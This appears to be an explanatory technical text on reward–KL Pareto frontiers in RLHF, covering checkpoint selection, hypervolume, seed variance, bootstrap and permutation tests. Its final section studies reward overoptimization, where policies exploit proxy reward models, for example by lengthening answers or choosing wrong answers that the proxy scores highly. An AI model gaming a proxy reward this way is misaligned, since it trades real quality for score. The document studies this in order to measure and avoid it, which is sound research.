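**A KL limit** suits a developer with evidence that the model behaves badly beyond some amount of drift. The developer chooses the checkpoint with the highest reward within the limit. A limit of 8 nats selects E, and raising it to 9 selects F, which has 0.30 more reward, so the developer may want to check whether the limit is really that exact. If mixtures are acceptable, answering with F 80% of the time and C otherwise stays within 8 nats and has a reward of 1.27, compared with 1.05 for E.

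With **a reward floor**, the developer instead sets the lowest acceptable reward and takes the checkpoint that reaches it with the least KL. A floor of 1.00 selects E, at 7 nats. A mixture that draws one response in eight from F reaches the same floor with at most 4.63 nats. This rule suits products that need a certain quality and would benefit little from further reward.

All of these rules need a number that can't be read off the frontier. The developer has to get it another way, for example by having people compare responses from C and F and checking whether F shows any unwanted behaviors.

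### The knee depends on the axes

Developers who can't name such a number often look for the knee, the point where the curve bends from steep to flat. Li, Chen and Yao (2020), in *How to Evaluate Solutions in Pareto-based Search-Based Software Engineering?*, observe that engineers typically prefer knee points when they find it too hard to say how much each objective matters. But the knee has several definitions, and the choice of axes can change which checkpoint is the knee.

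A common definition of the knee is the point on the frontier furthest above a straight line between its two ends. In the example, the line from A to H has a slope of 0.1. C is 0.55 above it and F is 0.45 above it, so C is the knee. These figures match the column for β = 0.1 because the rule is equivalent to fixing β at the average reward per nat over the whole frontier. That average depends on where training stopped. If the developer trained further and added a checkpoint with a reward of 1.42 at 20 nats, the slope would fall to 0.071 and the knee would move to F.

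Plotting reward against √KL also moves the knee to F, even without the extra checkpoint. F is then 0.23 above the line and C is 0.20 above. The data and the set of Pareto optimal checkpoints do not change.

Another definition is the point nearest the top left corner of the plot. *Discovering Preference Optimization Algorithms with and for Large Language Models* (2024) describes this corner as the optimal point, with perfect reward and minimal divergence. The nearest point depends on how the two axes are scaled. Dividing KL by 14 and reward by 1.40, so that both run from 0 to 1, makes C nearest, at a distance of 0.43. Dividing KL by 28 instead, as if the axis extended twice as far, makes F nearest at 0.32, with C at 0.35.

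In many runs the knee may not reflect anything about the model. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* reports that reward was roughly proportional to √KL for much of training. Such a curve is straight on a √KL axis and has no knee. On an ordinary KL axis it does have one, if the knee is the point furthest above the straight line between the curve's ends, and that point is always a quarter of the way along. A run that stops at 20 nats would have its knee at 5, and the same run continued to 100 nats would have it at 25. A knee is more convincing if it stays at the same checkpoint when the developer changes the axes and removes the last checkpoint.

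### Hypervolume

Hypervolume summarizes a whole frontier in one number. On a reward–KL plot, it is the area that the frontier dominates, bounded by a chosen reference point with high KL and low reward. This point is unrelated to the reference model. Guerreiro, Fonseca and Paquete (2020), in *The Hypervolume Indicator*, describe hypervolume as one of the most widely used measures of the quality of a set of solutions.

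To calculate it, we cut the area into vertical slices at each Pareto optimal checkpoint. The height of a slice is the highest reward available by the KL where the slice begins. With a reference point at 15 nats and zero reward, the example gives the following.

| KL range (nats) | Checkpoint that sets the height | Width × height | Area |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 2 | A | 2 × 0 | 0 |
| 2 to 4 | B | 2 × 0.60 | 1.20 |
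| 4 to 7 | C | 3 × 0.95 | 2.85 |
| 7 to 9 | E | 2 × 1.05 | 2.10 |
| 9 to 14 | F | 5 × 1.35 | 6.75 |
| 14 to 15 | H | 1 × 1.40 | 1.40 |
| Total | | | **14.30** |

If one frontier matches or beats every point of another, and the reverse isn't true, it has the larger hypervolume, as long as the reference point is far enough out to include the points that differ. But a frontier with a larger hypervolume doesn't necessarily dominate the other. It could be much better at low KL and slightly worse at high KL, and hypervolume alone wouldn't show where the differences are.

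The number also doesn't show how much each checkpoint matters. F's slice makes up almost half the total, but removing F would lower the total by only 0.50, because G would replace it from 10 nats onward. Without G in the set, removing F would lower the total by 1.50. Removing E would lower it by 0.20, although no β would select E.

The choice of reference point can determine which method has the larger hypervolume. Suppose one method produced B and C and another produced only F. With the reference point at 15 nats, B and C have a hypervolume of 11.65 and F has 8.10. At 30 nats, F leads by 28.35 to 25.90, because its higher reward counts over a wide KL range that neither method reached. *Dominance Move* (2017) gives an example in which a small shift in the reference point reverses the ranking. One set leads by 44 to 40 with the point at (11, 9), and the other leads by 49 to 48 with it at (10,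 11).

*On Scalability of Multi-Objective Evolutionary Algorithms on Combinatorial Optimisation Problems* (2026) describes a common convention that places the reference point beyond the frontier's worst value on each axis by a tenth of the frontier's range. For the eight checkpoints, this puts the reference point at 15.4 nats and a reward of −0.14, which raises the hypervolume from 14.30 to 17.02. Following a convention makes it harder to pick a favourable reference point, but all methods in a comparison must still use the same reference point.

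Multiplying an axis by a constant doesn't change which frontier has the larger hypervolume, so it doesn't matter whether KL is in nats or bits. Taking a square root, however, can reverse the order. With the reference point at 30 nats, F leads on the KL axis, but B and C lead by 3.65 to 3.34 on a √KL axis. A reported hypervolume should therefore come with its reference point, its axes and the plot.

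## How far can a frontier from a few runs be trusted?

The scan for Pareto optimal checkpoints treats every measured reward and KL as exact. It discarded checkpoint D, with a reward of 0.90 at 5 nats, because checkpoint C had a reward of 0.95 at 4 nats. Those rewards are averages over a limited number of prompts. Different prompts, or a second training run with the same settings, could have given D the higher reward.

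### Claims about weights and claims about settings

A frontier can support a claim about particular saved weights, such as "checkpoint C is Pareto optimal among these eight". Training has finished, so the only uncertainty comes from evaluating the weights with a limited number of prompts and responses. This kind of claim is enough for a developer choosing a model to release.

Researchers usually want to claim something about a setting or a method, for example that training with a β of 0.1 tends to produce Pareto optimal models. Such a claim covers future runs, and even runs with identical settings differ because the random seed changes things such as the order of the training prompts and the responses the policy samples. The claim's reliability therefore depends on how much results vary between seeds, as well as on evaluation noise.

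The checkpoints of one run share a seed, so twenty of them are not twenty independent tests of the setting. A lucky seed could raise reward by 0.08 throughout the run, and the points would still form a smooth, convincing curve. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a collection of practical lessons from reinforcement-learning post-training, warns against confusing three kinds of variation: spread across seeds, fluctuation between the checkpoints of one run, and differences between prompts. Only the spread across seeds determines how many runs a claim about a setting needs.

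### How likely is D to be better than C?

Suppose the developer scored C and D on 400 prompts each, with one response per prompt, and the rewards have a standard deviation of 1. Each average then has a standard error of $1/\sqrt{400}$, or 0.05. If the two sets of prompts are separate, the difference between the averages has a standard error of 0.071. D's average is 0.05 lower than C's, which is 0.71 standard errors.

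To turn this into a probability, we need to assume how plausible each possible true difference was before the measurement. If all differences were equally plausible (a flat prior), D has a 24% chance of truly having the higher reward. The chance would be somewhat larger under a prior that gives more weight to reward rising with KL.

Scoring both checkpoints on the same prompts makes the comparison much more precise. Some prompts get low rewards whichever model answers them, and this shared variation cancels when we subtract one average from the other. If the two checkpoints' rewards have a correlation of 0.8 across prompts, the standard error of the difference falls to 0.032, and D's chance of being better falls to about 6%. Getting the same precision with different prompts for each checkpoint would take 2,000 prompts per checkpoint.

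Now suppose C and D came from separate runs with different settings, and the question is which setting gives the higher reward on average. With one run per setting, the variance of the difference is

$$\mathrm{SE}^2 = \frac{2(1-\rho)\sigma^2}{n} + 2s^2$$

where σ is the standard deviation of the rewards, ρ is their correlation, $n$ is the number of prompts and $s$ is the standard deviation across seeds. If $s$ is 0.08, the standard error rises to 0.117, and the chance that D's setting is better rises to about 34%. More prompts shrink only the first term. Even with unlimited prompts, the chance would be 33%.

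The 6% and the 34% are both correct for the same data. C is very probably the better of the two models, but the developer has learned little about which setting to use next time.

### How much do seeds vary?

Amini and colleagues repeated the same RLHF run on a film-review task five times with each of two estimators of the KL gradient. With the ordinary Monte Carlo estimator, final reward and KL both varied widely between runs. With their Rao–Blackwellized estimator, all five runs reached a high reward at a moderate KL. Seed variation can therefore depend on the method, so measuring it for one method doesn't establish it for another.

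Other papers report the spread in accuracy instead of reward. *SD-Search* (2026) trains a 3-billion-parameter model to look up information while it reasons. *Correctness vs Efficiency* (2026) uses reinforcement learning to improve models' code. *LODESTAR* (2026) trains a component that helps a frozen language model choose answers from retrieved documents. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (Kirouane and Petrocheilos, 2026) uses supervised fine-tuning to make large models reason in Greek.

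| Experiment | Runs | Standard deviation across seeds, in points out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| *Correctness vs Efficiency*, 32 billion parameters | 3 | 0.2 to 0.5 |
| *Correctness vs Efficiency*, 7 billion parameters | 3 | 0.7 to 1.0 |
| *LODESTAR* | 3 | 0.5 |
| *SD-Search* | 5 | 0.8 |
| Kirouane and Petrocheilos | 3 | 4.4 |

*What Broke & Why* reports about 5 points for its own reinforcement-learning runs. These values differ by more than a factor of ten, so a standard deviation from another paper is a poor substitute for repeating one's own run. Supervised fine-tuning also may not always be steadier than reinforcement learning. *SD-Search* found it slightly steadier, but the 4.4-point spread came from supervised fine-tuning.

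The spread across seeds can also differ between measurements of the same runs. Across the three seeds in the Greek experiment, accuracy varied by 7.7 points and the share of answers without the requested final line ranged from 3% to 41%, while typical reasoning length stayed between 132 and 152 words. Reward and KL may also vary by very different amounts, so a frontier needs a standard deviation across seeds for each axis.

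Fixing the seed doesn't solve the problem. When the *LODESTAR* experimenters repeated a run with the same seed, the score still changed by 0.1 points. Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, note that computations on graphics processors are not always repeatable. More importantly, a result from one seed doesn't show how the method would do with others, and the chosen seed might favour one method.

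### What three, five or ten seeds can show

The width of the 95% confidence interval for an average over several seeds depends on the number of runs and the standard deviation across seeds. The interval is wide because the developer has to estimate that standard deviation from the same few runs.

| Runs | 95% half-width, in seed standard deviations | Half-width if the standard deviation is 0.08 |
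|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.5 | 0.20 |
| 5 | 1.2 | 0.10 |
| 10 | 0.7 | 0.06 |

If three runs at C's setting averaged 0.95, the interval would extend from 0.75 to 1.15, which includes both D's reward of 0.90 and the 1.05 of checkpoint E, at 7 nats. With five runs the interval would be half as wide, mostly because three runs give such a poor estimate of the spread. Kirouane and Petrocheilos calculate that their 4.4-point standard deviation has a 95% interval from 2.3 to 27.7 points.

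Pooling information across the settings in a sweep can reduce this problem. Suppose a developer trains three seeds at each of four values of β. If the seed standard deviation is similar at every β, all 12 runs can be used to estimate it. The half-width for each setting's average then falls from 2.5 to 1.3 standard deviations.

Kirouane and Petrocheilos also give a formula for the number of runs needed in each group to detect a true difference Δ:

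$$n \gtrsim 2\left(\frac{(z_{\alpha/2} + z_{\beta})\,s}{\Delta}\right)^2$$

For a test at the 5% level with a 90% chance of detecting the difference, the two $z$ values are 1.96 and 1.28. (The β in $z_\beta$ is the chance of missing the difference and is unrelated to the KL coefficient.) In their experiment, the largest effect needed about 11 runs per group, and an effect half that size needed about 40. For the 0.05 gap between C and D, with a seed standard deviation of 0.08, the formula gives 54 runs per setting. With a spread of 5 points, *What Broke & Why* gives 16 seeds per group for detecting a 5-point gain and about 99 for a 2-point gain.

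Large differences need far fewer runs. *SD-Search* reports averages of 42.8% and 40.4% for two reinforcement-learning methods, each with five seeds and a standard deviation of 0.8 points. The 2.4-point gap is three times the standard deviation, with a 95% interval of about 1.2 to 3.6 points. Three runs of each setting could similarly be enough to distinguish C's setting from that of F, the checkpoint with a reward of 1.35 at 9 nats.

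All these calculations assume roughly Gaussian variation, but that assumption fails when some runs collapse. The three Greek models scored 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4, which looks more like two normal runs and one failure than ordinary scatter. If one run in five fails, three runs will include no failures about half the time. Failures are easy to miss on a frontier because a failed run usually has low reward, so another checkpoint dominates it. Two methods could have identical frontiers even if one of them fails far more often. *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (2024), a reproduction of OpenAI's work on summarisation, avoids this problem by training with four seeds and including the failed runs in its analysis.

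Older reinforcement-learning research gives another reason for caution. Agarwal and colleagues trained five algorithms 100 times each on 26 Atari games, then repeatedly drew small groups of those runs to see how much a published result could have varied. Researchers in that field usually reported the median score across games, often from three or five runs, but it took 50 to 100 runs to narrow the uncertainty in that median satisfactorily. Fine-tuning starts from a capable model, so it may vary less than learning a game from scratch, and an average reward is a steadier statistic than a median over 26 games. The Atari results are therefore more useful as a warning about small samples than as a guide to how many RLHF runs are enough.

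### Why a frontier lies too high

A frontier keeps the checkpoints with the highest measured rewards, and those measurements are partly high by luck. If five runs have the same true reward and Gaussian noise, the highest measurement will be, on average, 1.16 standard deviations above the true reward. With 20 runs, it will be 1.87 above. Adding runs can therefore raise the measured frontier but never lower it, even when the new runs are no better than the old ones.

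Comparing best runs is most misleading when one method has had more attempts. Suppose two methods are equally good, and a researcher trains the established one five times and the new one 20 times. On average, the new method's best run will look better by 0.7 standard deviations, and the best of all 25 runs will belong to the new method 80% of the time. Tuning runs count as attempts too, since each was another chance to get a lucky result.

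A developer who uses the weights from the highest-scoring run keeps part of its lead, even if that lead came from a lucky seed. Suppose the standard deviation across seeds is 0.08 and the evaluation error, on separate prompts for each run, is 0.05. The combined standard deviation is 0.094, and seeds account for 72% of the variance. On average, 72% of the winning run's lead then comes from its weights.

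| Equal runs to choose from | Winner's expected lead over the true average | Part due to the weights | Part due to evaluation luck |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.05 | 0.04 | 0.01 |
| 5 | 0.11 | 0.08 | 0.03 |
| 20 | 0.18 | 0.13 | 0.05 |

Re-evaluating the winner on fresh prompts removes the evaluation luck. With five runs, its reward would drop by 0.03 on average, and the other 0.08 would remain because the model is better than those from the other runs. But a new run with the same setting would have neither advantage, so on average it would score the full 0.11 below the winner's original result. A claim about a setting therefore needs the average over all its runs, or new runs done after the researcher has chosen the setting.

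Noise can also create an apparent trade-off where none exists. Suppose 20 checkpoints at increasing KL all have the same true reward. The k-th checkpoint is on the frontier if its measured reward beats that of every checkpoint before it, which has probability 1/k. The expected number of frontier points is therefore $1 + 1/2 + \dots + 1/20$, or about 3.6. Measured reward rises with KL along these points, so extra drift appears to increase reward. Errors in KL add to the problem, because underestimating a checkpoint's KL makes it harder to dominate.

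Agarwal and colleagues found that selection had reversed a comparison between two Atari algorithms, CURL and the older DER. The paper introducing CURL used an evaluation protocol that involved taking maximum scores, instead of the usual practice of reporting performance at the end of training. When Agarwal and colleagues scored DER with CURL's protocol, it did far better than the published CURL results. Their own runs strongly suggested that DER was the better algorithm.

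Researchers can avoid much of this bias by deciding in advance which checkpoint to score. In the *LODESTAR* experiments, every run was scored at the final step of a fixed training budget, and the detailed tests used the run with the middle score of the three. A developer who needs to choose between checkpoints can instead hold out some prompts, choose using the rest, and report the reward on the held-out prompts.

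### Bootstrapping the frontier

Standard errors for separate checkpoints don't directly show how stable the frontier is, since a checkpoint's place depends on all those with lower KL. The bootstrap estimates this by repeating the analysis on resampled data:

1. For each setting, draw as many runs as it had, with replacement, keeping all the checkpoints of a run together.
2. Draw as many prompts as the evaluation had, with replacement, and use the same draw for every checkpoint.
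3. Recalculate the average rewards and KLs, then repeat the scan for Pareto optimal points.
4. Repeat this a few thousand times and record how often each point is on the frontier.

A claim about settings requires resampling both runs and prompts, but a claim about saved weights requires resampling only prompts, so the developer can skip step 1. Resampling individual checkpoints instead of whole runs would treat neighbouring checkpoints as independent and make the frontier look more certain than it is.

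The table below gives approximate results for the eight checkpoints from the previous section, treating their KLs as exact. The middle columns show what a bootstrap over 400 prompts would give. The last column shows the chance that a setting's average would be on the frontier if each trained checkpoint were the only run of its setting. One run per setting leaves no spread to resample, so this column uses an assumed seed standard deviation of 0.08.

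| Checkpoint | KL (nats) | Reward | Weights, separate prompts | Weights, same prompts | Setting, same prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (reference) | 0 | 0 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| B | 2 | 0.60 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| C | 4 | 0.95 | 100% | 100% | Over 99% |
| D | 5 | 0.90 | 24% | 6% | 34% |
| E | 7 | 1.05 | 91% | Over 99% | 75% |
| F | 9 | 1.35 | 100% | 100% | 99% |
| G | 10 | 1.30 | 24% | 6% | 33% |
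| H | 14 | 1.40 | 73% | 94% | 59% |

The scan only identified six checkpoints as Pareto optimal. By their shares, A, B, C and F are secure under every assumption, while H's place is doubtful once the claim is about its setting. Real seeds would also change the KLs, which could reorder settings as close together as C and D.

The bootstrap centres the noise on the measured rewards, so a checkpoint that scored well by luck in the original evaluation also scores well in most resamples. Only fresh prompts can reveal that luck. The bootstrap also works badly with very few runs, because so few values can't represent the full range of possible runs. For an average over three runs, its interval extends only about 0.9 standard deviations each way, compared with the 2.5 in the earlier table.

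Agarwal and colleagues confirmed that bootstrap intervals from three runs were too narrow. They got good results from ten runs by resampling within each game and combining the games, which gave them 260 scores. A researcher could do the same with a β sweep by resampling runs within each β and combining the results into one statistic, such as the average difference in reward between two methods. That statistic would be much more reliable than the shares for any single β.

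### Attainment curves

When each run has several checkpoints, it has its own frontier, and pooling all the runs hides the differences between them. Researchers in multi-objective optimisation use attainment curves to show a typical frontier. A run attains a combination of KL and reward if at least one of its checkpoints has at least that much reward and no more than that much KL. The 50% attainment curve shows the highest reward that at least half the runs attain at each KL limit.

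Here is an invented example with five runs of one method. Each entry is the best reward the run reached within the KL limit.

| KL limit (nats) | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Run 4 | Run 5 | Attained by at least 4 of 5 | Median | Pooled frontier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.95 | 0.88 | 1.04 | 0.91 | 0.97 | 0.91 | 0.95 | 1.04 |
| 8 | 1.21 | 1.15 | 1.10 | 1.30 | 1.02 | 1.10 | 1.15 | 1.30 |
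| 12 | 1.28 | 1.41 | 1.25 | 1.33 | 1.19 | 1.25 | 1.28 | 1.41 |

The pooled frontier takes its reward from run 3 at 4 nats, run 4 at 8 nats and run 2 at 12 nats. No single run came close to it at all three limits. The pooled frontier fairly describes the models the developer already has, but a developer about to do one more run should expect something nearer the median. The column for four runs out of five is useful to a developer who can do only one run and wants a reward they will probably reach.

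Unlike the pooled frontier, the median curve doesn't systematically rise as a researcher adds runs, and failed runs lower it instead of having no effect. It still needs enough runs to be stable. With only three, the median at each KL limit is just the middle value.

### Permutation tests and the Amini experiment

A researcher can use a permutation test to check whether an apparent difference between two methods could be due to chance. They pool all the runs, shuffle the method labels thousands of times, and after each shuffle recalculate a statistic such as one method's share of the frontier points. The p-value is the proportion of shuffles in which the statistic is at least as extreme as it was with the original labels.

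Amini and colleagues trained 18 models with each gradient estimator, using KL coefficients from 0.01 to 0.1. Models trained with the Rao–Blackwellized estimator made up 76% of the combined frontier and 95% of the frontier points with a KL below 5 nats. The researchers checked the 76% share with a permutation test, and both results were statistically significant.

Each estimator had 18 attempts, so none gained an advantage from having more. Selection is also unlikely to explain the result. A frontier favours methods whose runs vary more, because they produce more lucky extremes, but the losing estimator varied more in the five-run repeats. This argument would be weaker if that extra variation came mainly from failed runs.

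The percentages are harder to interpret. With one final model per run, a 95% share would require all 18 Rao–Blackwellized models and one competitor to be on the frontier below 5 nats. Those 18 models could then make up 75% or 78% of the whole frontier, depending on the number of competitors, but not 76%. The count may have included several checkpoints from each run, in which case the test should have shuffled whole runs so that each run's checkpoints kept the same label.

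The p-value from a permutation test can depend heavily on whether whole runs or individual checkpoints are shuffled. Suppose each of two methods has two runs, with ten checkpoints per run. There are only six ways to assign two of the four runs to each method, so shuffling runs can't give a one-sided p-value below 1/6, or 17%. Shuffling the 40 checkpoints individually could give a p-value below one in a million from the same data. When whole runs are shuffled, the smallest possible p-value is 5% with three runs per method and 0.4% with five.

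Runs at different settings can still count as repeats when comparing methods. Kirouane and Petrocheilos compared 15 separately trained models, some with a second training phase and some without. The 6.9-point difference between the groups was smaller than the 7.7-point range across their three seeds, so comparing two single runs could not have established it. Their permutation test across all 15 models gave a p-value of 0.0008. A β sweep with one seed per setting can provide the same kind of evidence about a method, though it provides little evidence about any particular β. If both methods used the same values of β, the permutation test should swap method labels only between runs with the same β.

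Consistent results across settings can strengthen the evidence from weak individual comparisons, as Brown and colleagues' results show. They attributed most of the difference between their algorithm's frontier and PPO's to noise. They also asked GPT-4o mini to compare the two methods' responses to 32 prompts, in both orders, at each KL coefficient. With so few prompts, each win rate has a standard error of 6 to 9 percentage points. But the new algorithm won more often at every coefficient, on both summarisation and dialogue. This pattern is better evidence than any one win rate because each coefficient involved separate training runs. However, all the comparisons within a dataset used the same 32 prompts, which makes the pattern weaker evidence than it appears.

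A small p-value shows only that the labels probably matter. Agarwal and colleagues recommend confidence intervals because intervals also show the size of the effect. For a frontier, a useful interval is for the difference in reward at a fixed KL. Reporting that method X gained 0.12 more reward at 8 nats, with a 95% interval from 0.03 to 0.21, is more informative than reporting either method's share of the frontier points.

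### The least a report should contain

A reader needs the following to judge a measured frontier:

- **Runs:** how many each method and setting had, including tuning runs and failures.
- **Prompts:** how many the evaluation used, whether every checkpoint answered the same ones, and the standard errors of reward and KL across prompts.
- **Seed variation:** the standard deviations of reward and KL over at least three runs, and preferably five, for one setting of each method.
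- **Selection:** how the researcher chose the checkpoints, and their rewards on prompts that played no part in the choice.
- **All the points:** the dominated checkpoints as well as the frontier, with a mark showing which run each came from.
- **Comparisons:** the difference in reward at a stated KL, with an interval that resamples whole runs.

A developer who can do only one run per setting can still report the frontier as a result about those particular models, with error bars calculated across prompts.

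## What happens to the frontier when the reward is only a proxy?

When training optimises a proxy reward, gold reward usually rises to a peak and then falls. The checkpoint at the peak dominates every later checkpoint with a higher KL, because it has more gold reward and less drift. Those later checkpoints can still be Pareto optimal on proxy reward, which keeps rising. A developer who sees only the proxy plot can't tell where the useful part of the frontier ends.

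In *Rubric Dropout* (2026), the proxy was a score against a written list of criteria. The policy trained on medical prompts, and the gold score came from a separate set of health questions. The gold score peaked at 31.2% around training step 240, then slipped to about 28% as the proxy rose to 72%. In a similar run on science prompts, the gold score fell 22 points from its peak within 600 steps.

The ideal frontier for gold reward never falls as the KL limit rises, because a higher limit still allows every policy that a lower one did. Policies with more gold reward exist at higher KL, but optimising the proxy leads to different policies.

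### Fitted curves for gold reward

Gao and colleagues measured the rise and fall using their 6-billion-parameter gold reward model and proxies of 3 million to 3 billion parameters. In each of 100,000 pairs of responses, they marked the one with the higher gold score as preferred, and they kept 10% of the pairs for validation. They then optimised a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against each proxy with best-of-n or PPO, and scored the results on gold reward. The PPO runs had no KL penalty.

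They set the initial policy's average reward to 0 and the variance of gold reward to 1. With $d = \sqrt{\mathrm{KL}}$, two formulas fitted the gold reward well:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

Here α and β are constants fitted separately for each method, and a larger β means that the proxy fails sooner. This β is unrelated to the KL coefficient.

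Each curve peaks where its derivative is zero. For best-of-n the derivative is $\alpha - 2\beta d$, so the peak is at $d = \alpha/(2\beta)$ and its height is $\alpha^2/(4\beta)$. (A figure caption in the paper mistakenly gives the peak's location, $\alpha/2\beta$, as the maximum gold score.) With α = 1 and β = 0.2, gold reward peaks at 1.25 when KL is 6.25 nats, which best-of-n reaches with about 1,400 samples per prompt.

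For RL the derivative is $\alpha - \beta - \beta \log d$, which is zero at

$$d = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$$

At the peak, the gold reward is β times $d$. With α = 1 and β = 0.4, the peak is at $d = e^{1.5}$, or 4.48, where the KL is about 20 nats and the gold reward is 1.79. The table follows this curve past its peak and includes an assumed proxy reward of 1.2√KL, in line with the roughly linear growth described earlier.

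| KL (nats) | Proxy reward | Gold reward | Pareto optimal on proxy? | Pareto optimal on gold? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.20 | 1.00 | Yes | Yes |
| 4 | 2.40 | 1.45 | Yes | Yes |
| 10 | 3.79 | 1.71 | Yes | Yes |
| 20 | 5.37 | 1.79 | Yes | Yes |
| 40 | 7.59 | 1.66 | Yes | No |
| 80 | 10.73 | 1.11 | Yes | No |

The checkpoint at 80 nats has twice the proxy reward of the one at 20 nats, but only as much gold reward as the policy had at about 1.4 nats.

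The curve is quite flat near its peak. Whatever the values of α and β, a checkpoint at half the peak's KL has 95% of the peak's gold reward under the RL formula, and one at twice the KL has 92%. Under the best-of-n formula, the figures are 91% and 83%. Stopping somewhat too early therefore loses little gold reward, and on both curves it loses less than overshooting by the same factor.

The location of the RL peak is much harder to estimate, because it depends exponentially on α/β. In the example, raising β from 0.4 to 0.5 would move the peak to 7 nats, and lowering it to 0.35 would move the peak to 41 nats. A small error in the fitted constants can therefore put the peak at the wrong KL, even if the curve fits the available checkpoints well.

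The best evidence for the best-of-n formula is that it fitted data collected after it was chosen. Gao and colleagues chose it using data up to n = 1,000, or about 6 nats, and then collected data up to n = 60,000, or about 10 nats. They also tested how well an RL curve fitted at low KL extrapolated to higher KL, but they chose the RL formula after seeing the high-KL data. The RL formula also can't be right very close to the reference model, where its slope is infinite, but a version with a finite slope, using $\log(1+d)$, extrapolated substantially worse.

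With larger proxies, gold reward peaked higher and at a larger KL. In the RL runs, α could be held constant across proxy sizes, while β fell smoothly as proxies grew. Policy size mattered less. A 6-billion-parameter policy started with more gold reward than the 1.2-billion one and gained less, but both peaked at almost the same KL.

Human judges have seen the same decline. When Stiennon and colleagues trained summarisation policies at a range of KL penalties, people's preference for the summaries rose and then fell as optimisation increased, and the reward model's scores eventually became negatively correlated with what people preferred.

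### Direct methods overoptimize too

DPO and related methods have no separate reward model for the policy to exploit, but they follow a similar pattern. In 2024, Rafailov and colleagues trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters on about 92,000 comparisons of Reddit summaries. They used three losses, each depending on the gap between the log ratios of the preferred and rejected responses. DPO's loss keeps falling as the gap widens, IPO's is lowest at a fixed gap, and SLiC's stops falling once the gap is large enough. They tested seven KL coefficients for each loss and model size, for a total of 63 configurations.

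For all three losses, the win rate judged by GPT-4 rose with KL and then fell. With weak KL penalties, most of the 6.9-billion-parameter runs did best within the first 25% of a single pass through the data, then got worse as KL kept rising. The 1-billion-parameter models began to overoptimize almost immediately, while the largest model trained with IPO showed little or no decline.

Rafailov and colleagues then fitted the RL formula to these results, using win rate in place of gold reward. Its error was half that of a quadratic in KL, but a quadratic in √KL, the form of the best-of-n formula, did about as well as the RL formula. The results therefore support a curve that rises more steeply than it falls when plotted against KL, but they don't favour the RL formula or the best-of-n formula. They would probably not reveal a small difference in fit, since each configuration had one seed and 256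 evaluation prompts. With 256 prompts, the standard error at a 50% win rate is about 3 percentage points.

One cause of the decline is that preference data leave most of the policy undetermined. Suppose the data contain two comparisons, one preferring response A to B and the other preferring B to A, and neither includes a third response, C. The DPO loss depends only on the difference between the log ratios of A and B. A reference model that gives A, B and C probabilities of 0.45, 0.45 and 0.10 already minimises the loss. A policy with probabilities of 0.01, 0.01 and 0.98 minimises it equally well, at a KL of 2.2 nats, although the data give no evidence that C is good. When Rafailov and colleagues trained a small network on a single comparison in a simulated task, training with each of the three losses moved substantial probability onto sequences that were not in the training data.

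### Why does gold reward fall?

An error in the proxy doesn't by itself make gold reward fall. Write the proxy reward as $U = V + X$, where $V$ is the gold reward and $X$ is the error. Suppose the two are independent and Gaussian under the reference model. The exponentially tilted policy weights each response by $e^{\lambda U}$, which equals $e^{\lambda V} e^{\lambda X}$, so it raises $V$ exactly as much as it would without the error. The error only adds to the KL, and the result is

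$$\text{gold gain} = \frac{\sigma_V^2}{\sqrt{\sigma_V^2 + \sigma_X^2}}\,\sqrt{2\,\mathrm{KL}}$$

If the gold reward and the error have equal variances, half of the proxy gain is a gain in gold reward. The gold gain is 71% of what a perfect proxy would give at the same KL. This frontier is lower than the ideal one, but it has no peak.

Gao and colleagues call this effect regressional Goodhart, after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. They point out that this effect can't explain the decline they observed. *Catastrophic Goodhart* gives a more general theorem for errors that are independent of gold reward. If both the error and gold reward have light tails and gold reward has no maximum, the optimal policy's gold reward grows without limit as the KL coefficient goes to zero.

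Gold reward can fall if the proxy's error depends on the quality of the response, as in this case adapted from a counterexample in *Catastrophic Goodhart*. Gold reward has a standard deviation of 1. The proxy is exact for responses whose gold reward is more than one standard deviation from the average, and has a Gaussian error with a standard deviation of 2 for the rest. The error averages zero at every level of quality. The policy samples from the reference model until a response's proxy reward exceeds a threshold.

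| Threshold | KL (nats) | Average proxy reward | Average gold reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 0.74 |
| 2 | 2.0 | 3.0 | 0.57 |
| 3 | 3.0 | 3.9 | 0.34 |

As the threshold rises, a larger share of the responses that pass are ordinary ones whose quality the reward model greatly overestimates, because excellent responses are much rarer. Even an unbiased reward model could therefore produce overoptimization.

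In a real reward model, errors probably grow as the policy moves away from the reward model's training data, and Gao and colleagues think this causes most of the decline. For example, if longer answers were always better in the training data, the reward model could learn that length is good in itself. The policy would then keep lengthening its answers after extra length had stopped helping. In other experiments, Gao and colleagues had seen policies write very long answers even when people would have preferred short ones.

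Their results for the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" show how optimizing a proxy can select a bad answer. Among 10 samples, a 12-million-parameter proxy scored "A sponge" highest, with a proxy reward of 0.23 and a gold reward of 0.48. Among 100, its top answer was about a tornado, with a proxy reward of 0.90 and a gold reward of −0.34. Among 30,000, its top answer was about a pothole, and the gold model gave this a reward of 0.55, higher than the correct answer, "A sponge". The gold model is therefore fallible too, and the experiments can't measure overoptimization that comes from the difference between its scores and human judgement.

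### Heavy-tailed errors

Heavy-tailed errors can do more damage, even at a very low KL. A distribution is heavy-tailed if very high values become rare more slowly than under any exponential distribution. *Catastrophic Goodhart* proves that if the reference model's proxy rewards have such a tail, then for any target proxy reward and any KL limit above zero, some policy reaches the target while staying within the limit.

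The proof works by moving a small probability onto responses with enormous rewards. Suppose that, for any $t$ above 1, a share $1/t^3$ of the reference model's responses have a proxy reward above $t$. One response in a billion then scores above 1,000, and those responses average 1,500. A policy that gives such responses 0.5% of the time gains about 7.5 in average reward at a KL of 0.07 nats. A policy that gives responses scoring above 100,000 just 0.005% of the time gains the same amount at a KL of 0.001 nats. Under an exponential tail, where a share $e^{-t}$ of responses score above $t$, a comparable gain requires a KL of about 5 nats, however extreme the responses are.

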